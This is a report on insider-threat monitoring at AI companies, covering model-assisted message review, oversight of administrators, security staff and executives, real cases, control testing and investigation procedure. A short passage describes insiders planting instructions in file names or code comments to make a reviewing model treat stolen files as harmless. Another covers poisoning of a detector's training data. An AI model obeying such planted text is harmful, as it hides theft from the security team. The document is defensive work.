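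What happens to the result matters more than whether a machine or a person reads a message first. A company could allow only a fixed set of security questions, record every search, and delete the model's notes on messages it didn't flag. It could also require a second person's approval before anyone searches a named employee's messages. These limits would slow the security team somewhat, but they would also keep managers from using the system to look people up.

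### Text written to mislead the model

Anyone whose messages a model reviews can write them to influence its judgment. Before emailing slides home, a thief could mention rehearsing a talk, as Dorota honestly did. In OrgForge-IT, Jax's messages use a deliberately neutral tone, and two of the ten models that noticed Tasha's irritation missed the change in Jax's tone. A more technical thief could put an instruction in a file name or code comment telling the reviewing model to treat the file as harmless, just as hidden text in a document can mislead an AI agent.

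Fixed rules and volume counts don't have this weakness, because they ignore what people say about themselves. A company should therefore keep them running alongside the model and stop the model from closing their alerts on its own. But a model that could only raise an alert's priority would lose its main advantage, which is finding innocent explanations.

A reasonable compromise is to let the model lower the priority only on evidence that the person couldn't easily have produced alone, such as a manager's request in a project ticket or a conference program that lists the talk. Dorota's message about the train wouldn't be enough, so her slides would stay in the queue until someone checked them. The check takes an analyst a minute or two, and a thief would have to fool another employee as well as the software.

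A colleague with access to Chris's account could also plant false evidence against Chris by sending messages in his name that make him look like a thief. The usual checks on who was using an account therefore apply to messages as much as to file access, even when a message reads like a confession.

### When complaints count as evidence

Tasha doesn't steal anything in the scenario. She complains, works odd hours and reads tickets from other departments, and a model has to flag her to get a perfect score. It may be reasonable to ask her why she reads those tickets. But at a company where people argue about whether a model is safe to release, a detector that treats irritation as a warning sign will flag many employees who are doing their jobs.

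The three dismissed OpenAI researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their firing had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI replied that it encourages such debates and doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who know that a model can search their messages may well hesitate before criticizing a release in writing. The company would then lose warnings it needs, including some about its own security.

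Tone is also weak evidence of theft. If 500 of 5,000 employees are unhappy in a given month and one of them is a thief, looking only at unhappy staff still leaves 499 innocent people, and it would miss a thief who is cheerful. A company can leave tone out of the model's instructions and lose little, since it mainly needs to explain file access and outgoing transfers.

Leak searches need a similar limit because they can identify an employee who told a regulator about a safety problem as well as one who sold a training method to a competitor. Before the search starts, a company should exclude contacts with regulators, lawyers and its own reporting channels, and have someone outside the security team confirm the exclusions. Otherwise the analyst will learn who made the report before anyone asks whether the company was entitled to look.

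## Monitoring administrators, security staff and executives

Leak searches, anomaly scores and limits on outgoing data work less well on people who can interfere with them. An administrator can delete a log or switch off the program that writes it, and a security analyst knows how much activity triggers an alert. Security teams call such people privileged users because they can change systems, permissions or logs. Executives may lack this technical power, but they can tell an investigator to drop a case.

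These groups are small enough that a company can investigate much weaker warning signs in them than in the rest of its staff, provided that nobody reviews alerts about themselves or their own boss. Suppose a company of 5,000 has 60 administrators, 25 security staff and 15 executives. Those 100 people produce 25,000 user-days a year, so a false positive rate of 1 percent would mean 250 false alerts a year, or one per working day, compared with 12,500 a year for the whole company.

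### Administrators

Administrators' ordinary work looks much like data theft. They copy whole disks to make backups, open other people's folders to repair permissions, and log in at three in the morning when a server fails. Anomaly scores don't reliably distinguish this work from theft, so it is better to log administrators' actions in detail and compare them with the requests they were handling.

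Session recording usually relies on a gateway, a server through which administrators must connect to reach sensitive machines. The gateway checks who they are, opens the connection with a password it never shows them, and records the commands they type and what appears on their screens. Because they don't know the password, they can't easily bypass the gateway. The company should also raise an alert on any administrative login that didn't come through it. Someone with a key to the server room can still bypass the gateway by plugging a keyboard directly into a machine.

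Hardly anyone will watch the recordings. If each of the 60 administrators opens ten 20-minute sessions a day, they produce 200 hours of recordings, which would take the company's entire security team of 25 a full working day to watch. It makes more sense to search the text of the commands and replay only the sessions that look odd.

A recording is also little use if the administrator can delete it. Like other logs, it should go straight to separate storage that someone else runs. If a server sends its logs every five minutes, an administrator who stops the transfer can erase up to five minutes of activity. When the server sends each entry immediately, the last entry received will usually be the command that stopped the transfer.

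Log storage needs its own accounts, which the administrators being monitored can't change, even if a different employee looks after it. Suppose Emil administers the company's login service and Farah looks after the logs. If Farah signs in through the login service, Emil can reset her password, sign in as her and delete any of the logs. Farah, in turn, shouldn't have administrative rights on the systems whose logs she keeps. A startup with three administrators may be too small to separate these jobs, in which case it could pay an outside firm to hold the logs.

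A careful insider may adjust the monitoring instead of switching it off. They could add their own account to the list of backup accounts that the DLP software ignores, raise an alert threshold slightly or shorten the time that the company keeps a log. Any such change should trigger an alert to someone other than the person who made it, showing the old and new settings. The company can also run the previous month's logs through both versions of the rules to see which alerts disappear under the new one. If most of those alerts concern the person who proposed the change, the company should find out why.

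The last step is to check each session against an approved task. Suppose Emil has a ticket, approved by someone else, to replace a failing disk on server 12 between 14:00 and 16:00. Software can check that the person, machine and time match, but a human or a language model has to judge whether his commands fit the task. If 95 percent of 600 daily sessions match automatically, someone has to check the other 30. Many of those will be emergencies for which the administrator wrote the ticket afterwards.

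### Edward Snowden at the NSA

A legitimate task can also be good cover for theft. Edward Snowden worked as a contractor at the US National Security Agency's site in Hawaii in 2012 and 2013, for much of that time as a systems administrator. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing stories based on classified documents he had copied. In a 2016 report, the House intelligence committee put the number of documents at about 1.5 million, though Snowden has disputed official estimates. The committee also found that he began mass downloading about two weeks after managers reprimanded him.

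Officials told NPR in 2013 that Snowden's job included moving sensitive documents to more secure parts of the network, so he had a reason to copy them. The New York Times reported in 2014 that he used an automated program to collect files. When someone questioned his activity, he gave a plausible explanation about network maintenance. His assigned work would have covered at least some of the copying, so a reviewer would have had to notice that he was copying far more than the work required.

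Reuters reported in October 2013 that the Hawaii site also lacked the latest anti-leak software, which the NSA used elsewhere, because the site's network had too little capacity to run it. The Times quoted officials insisting that Snowden would almost certainly have been caught at headquarters. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim.

The published official reviews are heavily redacted and cover the agency as a whole more than Hawaii. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the NSA still had not meaningfully reduced its number of privileged users or fully introduced technology to monitor them. The House committee concluded that year that the agency had not done enough to prevent another disclosure on that scale. An AI company should expect these measures to take a while, since an intelligence agency found them hard to introduce in the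 three years after such a loss.

### What NIST's catalogue requires

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers most of the measures for administrators. NIST also publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for government systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

| Control | What it asks for | Lowest baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Dividing conflicting duties among different people | Moderate |
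| AU-9(4) | Letting only some privileged users manage logging | Moderate |
| AU-9(2) | Storing logs on a physically separate system | High |
| SI-4(20) | Extra monitoring of privileged users | High |
| AU-14 | The ability to record a user's session | None |
| AU-6(8) | Analyzing the full text of privileged commands on a separate system | None |
| AU-9(5) | Two people's approval before anyone moves or deletes logs | None |

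An organization could therefore meet even the high baseline without recording any administrator sessions. An AI company that wants protection from its own administrators has to choose the last three controls itself.

There is very little evidence on how many insiders these controls catch. NIST gives no such figures, and there seems to be no published trial comparing sites with and without the controls. The trials of PRODIGAL and Facade measured how well software detects thieves in intact logs, which is easier than catching someone who can change the logs. The main argument for independent log storage is that administrators can't delete logs they can't access, which seems a good enough reason to pay for it.

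### Security staff

AI companies are hiring many more people to watch their staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

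Internal risk investigators have a lot of access. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about hiring for these jobs, reports that Anthropic's investigators handle technical alerts, run investigations from start to finish and conduct sensitive interviews with staff. Anthropic also expects them to use Claude to work faster. OpenAI wants senior investigators who can write their own complex searches of security logs. One person could choose whom to investigate, search the records and interpret the results. The companies may well have other people check this work, but a job advertisement wouldn't usually explain how.

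An analyst with access to the monitoring system could steal research while staying below the alert thresholds, or use the system to read about a colleague, an ex-partner or a manager. NSA staff have misused surveillance systems for personal reasons like these. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the agency's inspector general listed 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another monitored foreign women's phone numbers between 1998 and 2003, and was discovered after a woman he was involved with told someone that she suspected him.

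The four-day audit is encouraging, but the 12 cases are only the ones the agency knows about. A company can copy the method by requiring analysts to enter a case number and a reason before each search. Software then checks that the case exists, that the analyst is assigned to it and that the person named in the search is part of it. These checks catch most casual snooping immediately, but they don't catch an analyst who opens a false case, so someone outside the team should also approve new cases about named employees.

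Random checks are a useful addition, but mainly against repeated misuse. Suppose the 25 security staff make 1,000 searches a day and an outside reviewer reads a random 5 percent of them. If an analyst makes one improper search a day, the reviewer has about a 64 percent chance of reading at least one of them within 20 working days. If the analyst makes only one improper search in total, the chance is 5 percent. The reviewer should therefore read every search about an executive, another member of the security team or the analyst's own account, and randomly sample the rest.

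Analysts can also protect someone by closing an alert. To guard against this, a second analyst can reassess a sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decision. The second review also catches honest mistakes, which are probably much more common.

When the suspect is an investigator, the inquiry needs people who don't share the suspect's manager and can get the logs without asking the security team. They also need a separate place for their notes, since the suspect may be able to read every file in the team's usual case system. At a large company, internal audit or the legal department could do this. At a smaller one, everyone in security has probably worked together for years, so an outside firm is a better choice. The company should sign the contract in advance, because the suspect might see a sudden request for outside investigators.

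The security team can investigate the auditors using records of the auditors' searches. If each team can review the other, one dishonest person on either team can't stop an investigation from starting, although two working together still might.

CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors laptops and servers for attacks, dismissed an insider in October 2025. It confirmed the dismissal in November, after hackers posted pictures of its internal screens on Telegram. CrowdStrike said an internal investigation had found that he shared pictures of his screen outside the company. It said its systems were never compromised and that it had referred the case to law enforcement. The hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the network. They claimed to have received cookies that would let them sign in as an employee, but said CrowdStrike had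 already shut off his access.

If the hackers' account is true, CrowdStrike acted just in time. It dismissed him about a month before the pictures became news, so it didn't learn of him from the publicity. But the company did not say what his job was or what had made it suspicious, so its own software, a colleague or somebody else could have noticed him.

### Peter Williams at Trenchant

Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, had an administrator's view of the network and took part in investigating his own thefts. Trenchant is a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into devices. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says he took software, including at least eight exploit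 components, over three years and sold it to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that he admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses.

TechCrunch reported in November 2025, citing court documents, that Williams was a "super-user" of Trenchant's secure network, which let him see all of its activity, logs and data. He carried the exploits out on an external drive. After Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its products had reached an unauthorized broker, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. He could therefore see the records of his own theft and help decide what they meant.

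Trenchant fired another employee after Williams accused him of stealing and leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, according to *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*. The man says in TechCrunch's *U.S. government accuses former L3Harris cyber boss of stealing trade secrets* that the company made him a scapegoat. He worked on iPhone exploits and says he would not have had access to the Chrome tools. Three former employees said Trenchant did restrict access by platform. An independent investigator with the access logs could probably have checked within a day whether he had access to the Chrome tools.

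Before a company appoints someone to investigate a leak, it should list everyone who had access to the leaked material and choose a person who is not on the list and doesn't report to anyone on it. This rule would have kept Williams away from the inquiry. At a small unit whose boss has access to everything, following it means choosing someone from the parent company or from outside both.

According to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. That background would have reassured most employers. AI companies now recruit from similar agencies. Most of those recruits are presumably honest, but companies should not exempt them from monitoring because of where they used to work.

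### Executives and their exemptions

Peter Warmka, a former CIA officer who now trains executives, says many senior executives believe that some security measures for lower-level staff don't apply to them. He told Sataua (2026), in *A former FBI operative says the easiest way into a company*, that this makes them seem more vulnerable to spies. An executive might want to use a personal phone for work, keep administrative rights on a laptop or avoid DLP warnings that interrupt an urgent email. It is unclear how many companies agree to such requests.

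The one good reason to treat executives differently is that their messages cover mergers, layoffs and legal advice, which a junior analyst shouldn't read. A company can solve that by limiting who reviews executives' alerts while still recording their activity. If an exemption is unavoidable, it should have a written reason and an end date, and the person who approves it shouldn't report to the executive who requested it.

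Meta has reportedly applied this principle to the Menlo Park building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that other staff cannot enter the building and that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Access therefore depends on a reason for the visit instead of on rank. The rule covers only physical entry, so Meta would need similar limits on the lab's files to keep a senior vice-president from reading them elsewhere.

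Removing access is also more reliable than scoring executives' behavior. Fifteen executives with different jobs make a poor peer group, and people who meet every team have a plausible reason to open almost any document. But a chief financial officer never needs to copy model weights, so the company can remove that permission, and a spy who takes over the account can't use it to copy them.

Executive assistants need separate attention because many of them can read their boss's email, calendar and files. An assistant to the chief executive may see more secrets than most vice-presidents while being paid much less. If the assistant signs in with the executive's password, the logs show only the executive. Most email systems let an executive delegate access, so the assistant can use their own account and the logs show who acted. The company can then give an assistant who schedules meetings access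 only to the calendar, and withdraw it when the assistant changes jobs.

Travel weakens several controls. Warmka's training covers eavesdropping in hotel rooms and on the way to meetings, attempts to collect data from executives' devices, and interpreters who may work for intelligence services. Under NIST's control CM-2(7), organizations issue specially configured devices for trips to risky places and apply extra safeguards when the traveler returns. For example, an executive could carry a loaned laptop that holds only the documents for the trip, and the company could wipe it afterwards.

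When an executive travels, entering the itinerary into the monitoring system is safer than switching off alerts about foreign logins. Security teams are often tempted to switch them off, but a stolen password would be hardest to notice while the executive is away. If the executive is due in Singapore from Monday to Wednesday, a login from Singapore on Tuesday needs no alert, but one from Frankfurt does.

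### Reporting above the chief executive

A head of security who reports to the chief executive can't easily investigate the chief executive. Huxiu quotes a recruiter of security staff as saying that security teams have no veto and executives can do what they want. It also reports that Nvidia spent nearly $4 million protecting its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in its 2026 fiscal year. Bodyguards can protect an executive from attackers, but they can't stop a spy from becoming the executive's friend or romantic partner.

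Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid scrutiny of his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of spying for China. China denies the allegation. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. The board opened an independent investigation, which Nvidia described as a response to recent reporting that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. It is not publicly known whether anyone inside the company had raised a concern earlier.

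The board gave the investigation to a committee of independent directors, which kept it away from Huang, who was a director until he resigned. According to Nvidia, the independent directors then hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm. This arrangement is sensible, but the board had to make it in a few days while the story was in the news. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had no board chair or compliance chief at the time, so employees could not take concerns to either, as they otherwise might have.

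A company can name in advance a board committee to receive any serious alert about a senior executive, and let the head of security contact its chair without management's permission. The committee should hire its own lawyers, as US law already allows audit committees of listed companies to do, instead of relying on the general counsel, who usually reports to the chief executive. It should also secure copies of the relevant logs before the executive learns of the inquiry.

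Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Sataua that executives may be too attached to the other person to heed a warning from security staff. He recommends giving others a way to intervene. The head of security may still hesitate to use it if the chief executive can fire them, so the committee should have to approve that dismissal.

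## Testing the controls against staff who know them

Engineers who have never worked in security learn a lot about how their company monitors them. They notice which uploads the software blocks, and some of them build the systems that produce the logs. If a company tests its controls only against people who know nothing about them, it will probably overestimate how many thieves it would catch.

### Where monitoring is weakest

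Monitoring is least effective against people who take material they need for their work. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens) points out that even well-chosen access controls offer no protection in such cases, and Facade has the same gap.

In 2021, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, ran an experiment in which 150 employees searched for sensitive information on a live company network, collected it and sent it out (MITRE, *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat*, 2024). One group did this as ordinary work for a customer, and another did it for a competitor. A third group also worked for the competitor and had deep expertise in cybersecurity, like many staff at an AI company. MITRE concluded that anomaly detection and DLP were not helpful for detecting insider risk.

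This result is worse than Google's trial of Facade would suggest, but MITRE's summary gives no detection rates to compare. The study's design also made the test harder for anomaly detectors, because the honest group carried out the same unusual task as the others. A follow-up, MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), found that many ways of removing data broke no rule. Logs often showed the transfer, but malicious use was difficult to tell from normal use. MITRE therefore advises companies to focus on risky activity before the transfer. This makes sense for code and documents, but for model weights the transfer is still the hardest step to hide.

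The controls are also weak against staff who take small amounts of data over a long time. Tracking the total data transferred over long periods helps a great deal to protect model weights, but much less to protect code, which is much smaller. Code could also fit through the small hidden channel that remains in a model's answers.

Some routes have no sensor, and a company may not know which. Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, tested a detection system on a company's internal network and found afterwards that two of the eight simulated thefts had bypassed their sensors. A wrong setting on a user's machine had accidentally sent the traffic another way.

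Monitoring cannot record what an engineer remembers, but testers can at least count how many employees can open the document that explains an idea.

### When theft becomes part of the training data

Facade could learn to treat a long-running theft as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding copies of their simulated attack to the training data. The number of copies they could add before Facade missed the attack depended on how many events analysts examined.

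| Copies of each attack event | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Still found attack events when analysts examined 1 event in 100,000 |
| Up to 16 | Still found attack events when analysts examined 1 event in 10,000 |
| 256 or more | Did worse than picking events at random |

The bad data that caused the failure made up only 0.0025 percent of the training data (256 copies of each of 980 attack events, or about 251,000 of roughly 10 billion events). Facade coped with a far larger share of random errors because those are spread over many people and resources. The copies all linked the same few people to the same few resources, so the model learned that these pairs belonged together and ranked them as less suspicious than ordinary activity.

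The experiment is a worst case in one respect, since the copied events were exactly the ones Facade later had to find. An insider also can't paste events into the logs and would have to visit the same material repeatedly. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the first visit would still score highly. But an analyst could dismiss that first alert, and later visits would then look more and more normal. A company should therefore keep dismissed alerts and review them again if the same person comes up for another reason.

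### Why trying to look normal can attract attention

Someone who wants to look normal usually has to do extra things that other people may notice. For example, Facade models employees partly from their meetings and code reviews, and an employee who suddenly seeks these out with people in an unrelated department will make colleagues wonder why. Kantchelian and colleagues add that attempts to evade Facade may set off simpler rules. According to Maloof and Stephens, avoiding network sensors is also risky because it takes specific technical knowledge, gives the insider little feedback on whether it worked, and may itself be a serious violation.

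Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (2009), Caputo, Stephens and colleagues gave 61 MITRE employees a monitored laptop and the same research task, with up to ten hours to complete it. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that they were collecting inside information for a new employer, and told the rest that they were working toward a promotion. The malicious group split the work into more sessions and approached information indirectly, which the researchers interpreted as attempts to avoid the monitoring. The honest group showed no significant signs of trying to avoid it.

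The malicious group also handed over an average of 375 megabytes, more than five times the honest group's 69, even though they were trying to be discreet. The honest group spent more time summarizing and organizing what they found. However, the laptops were only for the study, so participants didn't have everyday work on them that could disguise their activity, as real employees do.

A company can also send staff messages that an insider might respond to differently from everyone else. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, studied this method in its *SCITE* program from 2016 to 2019. For example, a message might hint that certain file searches could attract notice. Someone searching for work would probably ignore it, while a spy might stop. *Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* gives the example of an email announcing a thorough check of all hard drives. A sudden mass deletion of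 files after that email would be suspicious.

In *Using alternate reality games to find a needle in a haystack*, Matthews, Wasko and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of message in a realistic role-play in which each participant took a turn as an honest employee and as an insider. Messages that offered a chance to get desirable information worked best. For instance, participants playing insiders were more likely to apply for an administrative position with extra access.

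I expect many more false alarms in a real company. Honest employees also apply for better jobs, and they delete personal files, such as holiday photos, from their work laptops before an inspection. If 3 percent of 5,000 honest employees deleted files after the email, the security team would have to investigate 150 innocent people.

### Running a test

A useful test starts with volunteers who have real access and a written mandate. The mandate should state what they may do, what is off limits and the dates of the test, and a senior person outside the security team should sign it. Without it, a volunteer who gets caught could face a real accusation. The analysts shouldn't know about the test, or they will look harder than usual.

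A test like this needs someone who knows what both sides are doing. Maloof and Stephens used a go-between to keep the people playing thieves apart from the researchers running the detector. The go-between added each simulated theft to the logs and told the researchers only which month it was in. The people playing thieves marked the start and end of their activity so that the go-between could remove it from the logs afterwards.

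Volunteers should receive a goal, such as finding out how the next model is trained, and choose their own methods. Giving them a script mostly tests whether the detector can find the methods its designers anticipated. For this reason, Google gave its volunteers goals but no plans.

The company should plant assets for the volunteers to take. A file of random numbers with the same size and permissions as the real weights tests the controls without putting a model at risk. An invented research memo can do the same for documents if the DLP software treats it as sensitive. Anything the volunteers send out should go to a server that the company controls.

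It also helps to have some volunteers do similar work for an honest reason, as MITRE did. If the software flags both groups equally often, it is detecting the unusual task rather than the theft. The company should also record which uninvolved employees the software flags. In the test by Maloof and Stephens, people in nontechnical administrative jobs were 10 percent of users but accounted for 39 percent of false alarms, because their work took them across the whole organization.

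The results should show whether each control recorded the activity, whether it raised an alert and whether an analyst acted in time. In Maloof and Stephens's study, the sensors recorded one theft of software that no detector was designed to find, which calls for a new detector. The sensors did not record two other thefts, which call for a new sensor.

A detection rate also depends on what the company counts. Maloof and Stephens report that their system flagged insiders on 16 of 19 active days, while flagging an average of 23 of 1,548 users a day. It caught five of the six thefts they counted. They left out two others that bypassed the sensors, which is fair when judging the detector. A company that wants to know how well it is protected should include them, which lowers the result to five of eight.

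### What zero detections out of ten means

Suppose ten volunteers each take a planted file and the company detects none of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 0 to 31 percent. The upper limit is the rate p at which ten misses in a row would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

The result is strong evidence that the controls miss most thefts of this kind. It doesn't show that they miss all of them, since a system that catches 10 percent of thefts would still miss ten in a row about 35 percent of the time. It also doesn't show whether the controls deter people or how well they would work against other methods.

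| Thefts in the test | Highest plausible rate if none detected | Lowest plausible rate if all detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 17% | 83% |
| 50 | 7% | 93% |

These limits assume that the thefts are independent. Ten attempts by one person using one method are closer to one independent attempt than to ten, and volunteers who share ideas also tend to succeed or fail together.

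The company should repeat the test after each change to the controls, but small improvements are hard to confirm. If it detects none of ten thefts before a change and three of ten afterwards, the difference could easily be luck, since all three detections would fall in the second round about one time in ten even if the change did nothing. If it detects five of ten afterwards instead, that chance drops to about 1 in 60. Simple blocks need far fewer repetitions, because one successful copy to a USB drive is enough to show that a rule meant to stop every such copy doesn't.

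### Whether to tell staff what is monitored

The main security argument for openness is deterrence, and the evidence is fairly good for ordinary misconduct. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Awareness of security policies, training and monitoring all appeared to reduce intention to misuse systems, and the expected severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey with 303 responses from a Taiwanese medical center, found that both severity and certainty predicted whether staff intended to follow the rules. Both studies measured stated intentions, which are a weak guide to behavior.

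Studies of actual behavior are more convincing. *Cleaning House* examined 392 restaurants whose owners introduced software to detect employee theft. Theft fell, mainly because staff changed their behavior rather than because the thieves left.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial with 444 hospital employees who had opened patient records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say it had noticed. Only 4 of them (2 percent) did it again within the study's seven months, compared with 90 of the 225 (40 percent) who received no email. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized, although it also says the hospital chose the recipients at random, and one of its authors worked for the company Protenus. Still, the difference is very large. Nearly all the repeat visits were to the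 same patient's record, so the employees were probably curious about someone they knew, and such curiosity is much easier to discourage than espionage.

Deterrence also has limits. In *Good News and Bad News About Incentives*, Gaia, Wang and colleagues report a scenario study in which people who thought they would probably be caught were less willing to leak medical records. But when the scenario included a friend who needed emergency medical transportation, 338 of 523 participants said they would accept $50,000 for a celebrity's records.

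Being open about monitoring is also fairer, and it can prevent false alarms. If Dorota had known that the company checks email sent to personal addresses, she could have asked for an approved way to rehearse her talk on the train.

The argument for keeping the controls secret is that their details are most useful to someone who means harm. Honest staff have little use for the exact transfer size that triggers an alert. People who know what an employer monitors can also work out what it doesn't. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. The monitoring had no effect on theft, and 10 percent of the students stole.

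Whether a company should publish the details of its monitoring or keep them secret depends on how many people publishing would deter. Suppose ten employees would steal if the monitoring were secret, and the company would catch half of them, leaving five successful thieves. If publishing the details cut the detection rate to 30 percent but deterred three of the ten, about as many would succeed (4.9 on average). Deterring five would reduce that to 3.5, while deterring only one would raise it to 6.3. The people who are easiest to deter are probably also the least dangerous, which favors secrecy somewhat.

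A company can get most of the deterrence without publishing everything. Google makes Facade's method public within the company and has released a version of its code, but keeps the trained model and the data about individual employees private. An AI company could tell staff which systems it records, who can read the records, how long it keeps them and what happens after an alert, but keep alert thresholds, the locations of canaries and the dates of tests secret. Caps on outgoing data and two-person approval should work even if everyone knows about them, and testing them with volunteers who have the full rules is a good way to check.

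## Moving from an alert to a finding about a person

A company has to decide what happens after an alert before it can tell its staff, and it should assume that any given alert is probably wrong. "An alert is not evidence of misconduct," Angdembay writes. A high score can mean that the day was unusual for that person, or only that the person differs from the staff whose data trained the software, and the score doesn't show which.

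Angdembay summarizes incident-response guidance from Carnegie Mellon's CERT group, which separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that tries to confirm or disprove it. The guidance also stresses confidentiality and documented procedures. Investigators can easily forget to try to disprove a suspicion, because they usually open a case hoping to find something.

### What each stage decides

The stages below are one way to keep detection and inquiry apart.

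| Stage | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrichment | Do other records already explain the activity? | Software |
| First review, without the name | Would this be worrying whoever did it? | An analyst |
| Revealing the name | Does the analyst need to know who it was? | A second person, who records the reason |
| Check for innocent explanations | Is there an ordinary reason for it? | The analyst |
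| Formal inquiry | What did the person do, and did it break a rule? | An investigator, with legal and HR staff |
| Closure or referral | Should the company drop the case, discipline the person or call the police? | Someone who did not investigate |

Hiding an employee's name makes it harder for an analyst to go easy on a friend or to enjoy catching someone they dislike. At a company that worries about foreign governments, a name that sounds Chinese or Saudi could also make the same log entries look more suspicious. Microsoft's insider-risk software replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default.

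Pseudonyms offer little protection in small teams. If only one person at the company negotiates chip purchases, their job title identifies them. The first reviewer should see a broad category, such as "engineer, one to three years at the company", and request more detail only when it would change the decision.

### An engineer in an unfamiliar folder

Goran is a fictional research engineer. At 23:40 on a Wednesday, his account opens 42 files belonging to a project called Heron. He has never opened the project's files before, and the software raises an alert.

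Enrichment takes a few seconds. The activity came from Goran's usual laptop on his home network, and no files left the company. He wasn't on call, and no work ticket in his name mentions Heron. None of this explains the alert, so the software sends it to an analyst, replacing his name with "Person 4417".

The analyst notices that 36 of the files were opened within 50 seconds, which suggests that a program opened them. Someone then spent 20 minutes on the other six, one of which was a memo about unpublished results. She would want an explanation for this no matter who the person was. She asks for the name because she needs it to search tickets and AI prompts, and a colleague outside her team approves the request. The system records the reason, the time, and the names of the analyst and the approver.

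The prompt log shows that Goran's coding assistant opened the 36 files while searching for an error message. At 23:10, Ines, who works on the Heron project, had opened a ticket about a failed Heron training run. The software missed the ticket because it searched only for tickets in Goran's name. Ines confirms that she asked him for help. This accounts for everything except the memo, which had nothing to do with the failure. When the analyst asks Goran about the memo, he says he was curious.

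That is believable, and nothing suggests theft, so she closes the case. A short reminder about reading other teams' documents would be proportionate, given how well a single email worked on the hospital employees who had opened patient records. The company should also find out why Goran could open the memo.

Asking Goran at the start might have settled all this in five minutes. If someone had stolen his password, he would be the best person to say he was asleep at the time. Investigators often avoid asking early because a thief would learn of the inquiry and could destroy evidence, but employees can't delete properly stored logs. When nothing has left the company, an early and friendly question is usually worth the risk. If a transfer is under way, the company should stop it before asking.

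Suppose Ines never asked for help and Goran's account emailed the memo to a personal address. The case would go to a formal inquiry. The investigator would start by preserving the logs and writing down the allegation, the dates and the systems to search. In the meantime, the company could suspend his access to Heron, which causes little disruption and doesn't require a finding against him.

The finding should state separately what the account did, who was using it, whether a rule forbade the act and whether the person knew the rule. Logs help establish the first two but are much less help with the rule, which can be the main point in dispute. Huxiu recounts that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 for leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers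 for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the time. If that is right, the case depended on whether the document was confidential, which a log of the transfer couldn't have settled.

Some inquiries will end without an answer. The company needs an "unresolved" category for these cases and should treat the person the same as someone it has cleared, because otherwise an investigation that finds nothing can still damage their career.

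### Innocent explanations and how to check them

The analyst should work through a fixed list of explanations, because it is easy to stop at the first one that fits or skip those that seem dull.

| Possible explanation | Records to check | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency work | On-call roster, incident tickets for the whole project | Whether every file related to the emergency |
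| A colleague asked for help | Tickets, messages, the colleague's own account | Whether the colleague is covering for a friend |
| A change of team | HR transfer records, the new manager | Whether the person started reading before the move |
| Travel or a wrong clock | Calendar, login location, other logs of the same event | Why the person needed the files |
| An AI agent opened the files | Prompt log, the agent's task identifier | Whether the person asked for those files |
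| Backup or indexing software | Name of the program in the laptop's log | Whether someone changed its settings |
| A link sent to many people | The message, other readers that day | Why the person went on to open more files |
| The project moved or renamed its folder | File history | Little, if the person used the old folder |
| Someone else used the account | Device, security key, badge records, overlapping sessions | Who it was |

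Some of these records are much more private than others. An analyst can check the on-call roster and the file history before learning anyone's name, and should read messages only if the less private records don't explain the alert. In Goran's case, the analyst didn't need to read his chats because Ines could confirm the request herself.

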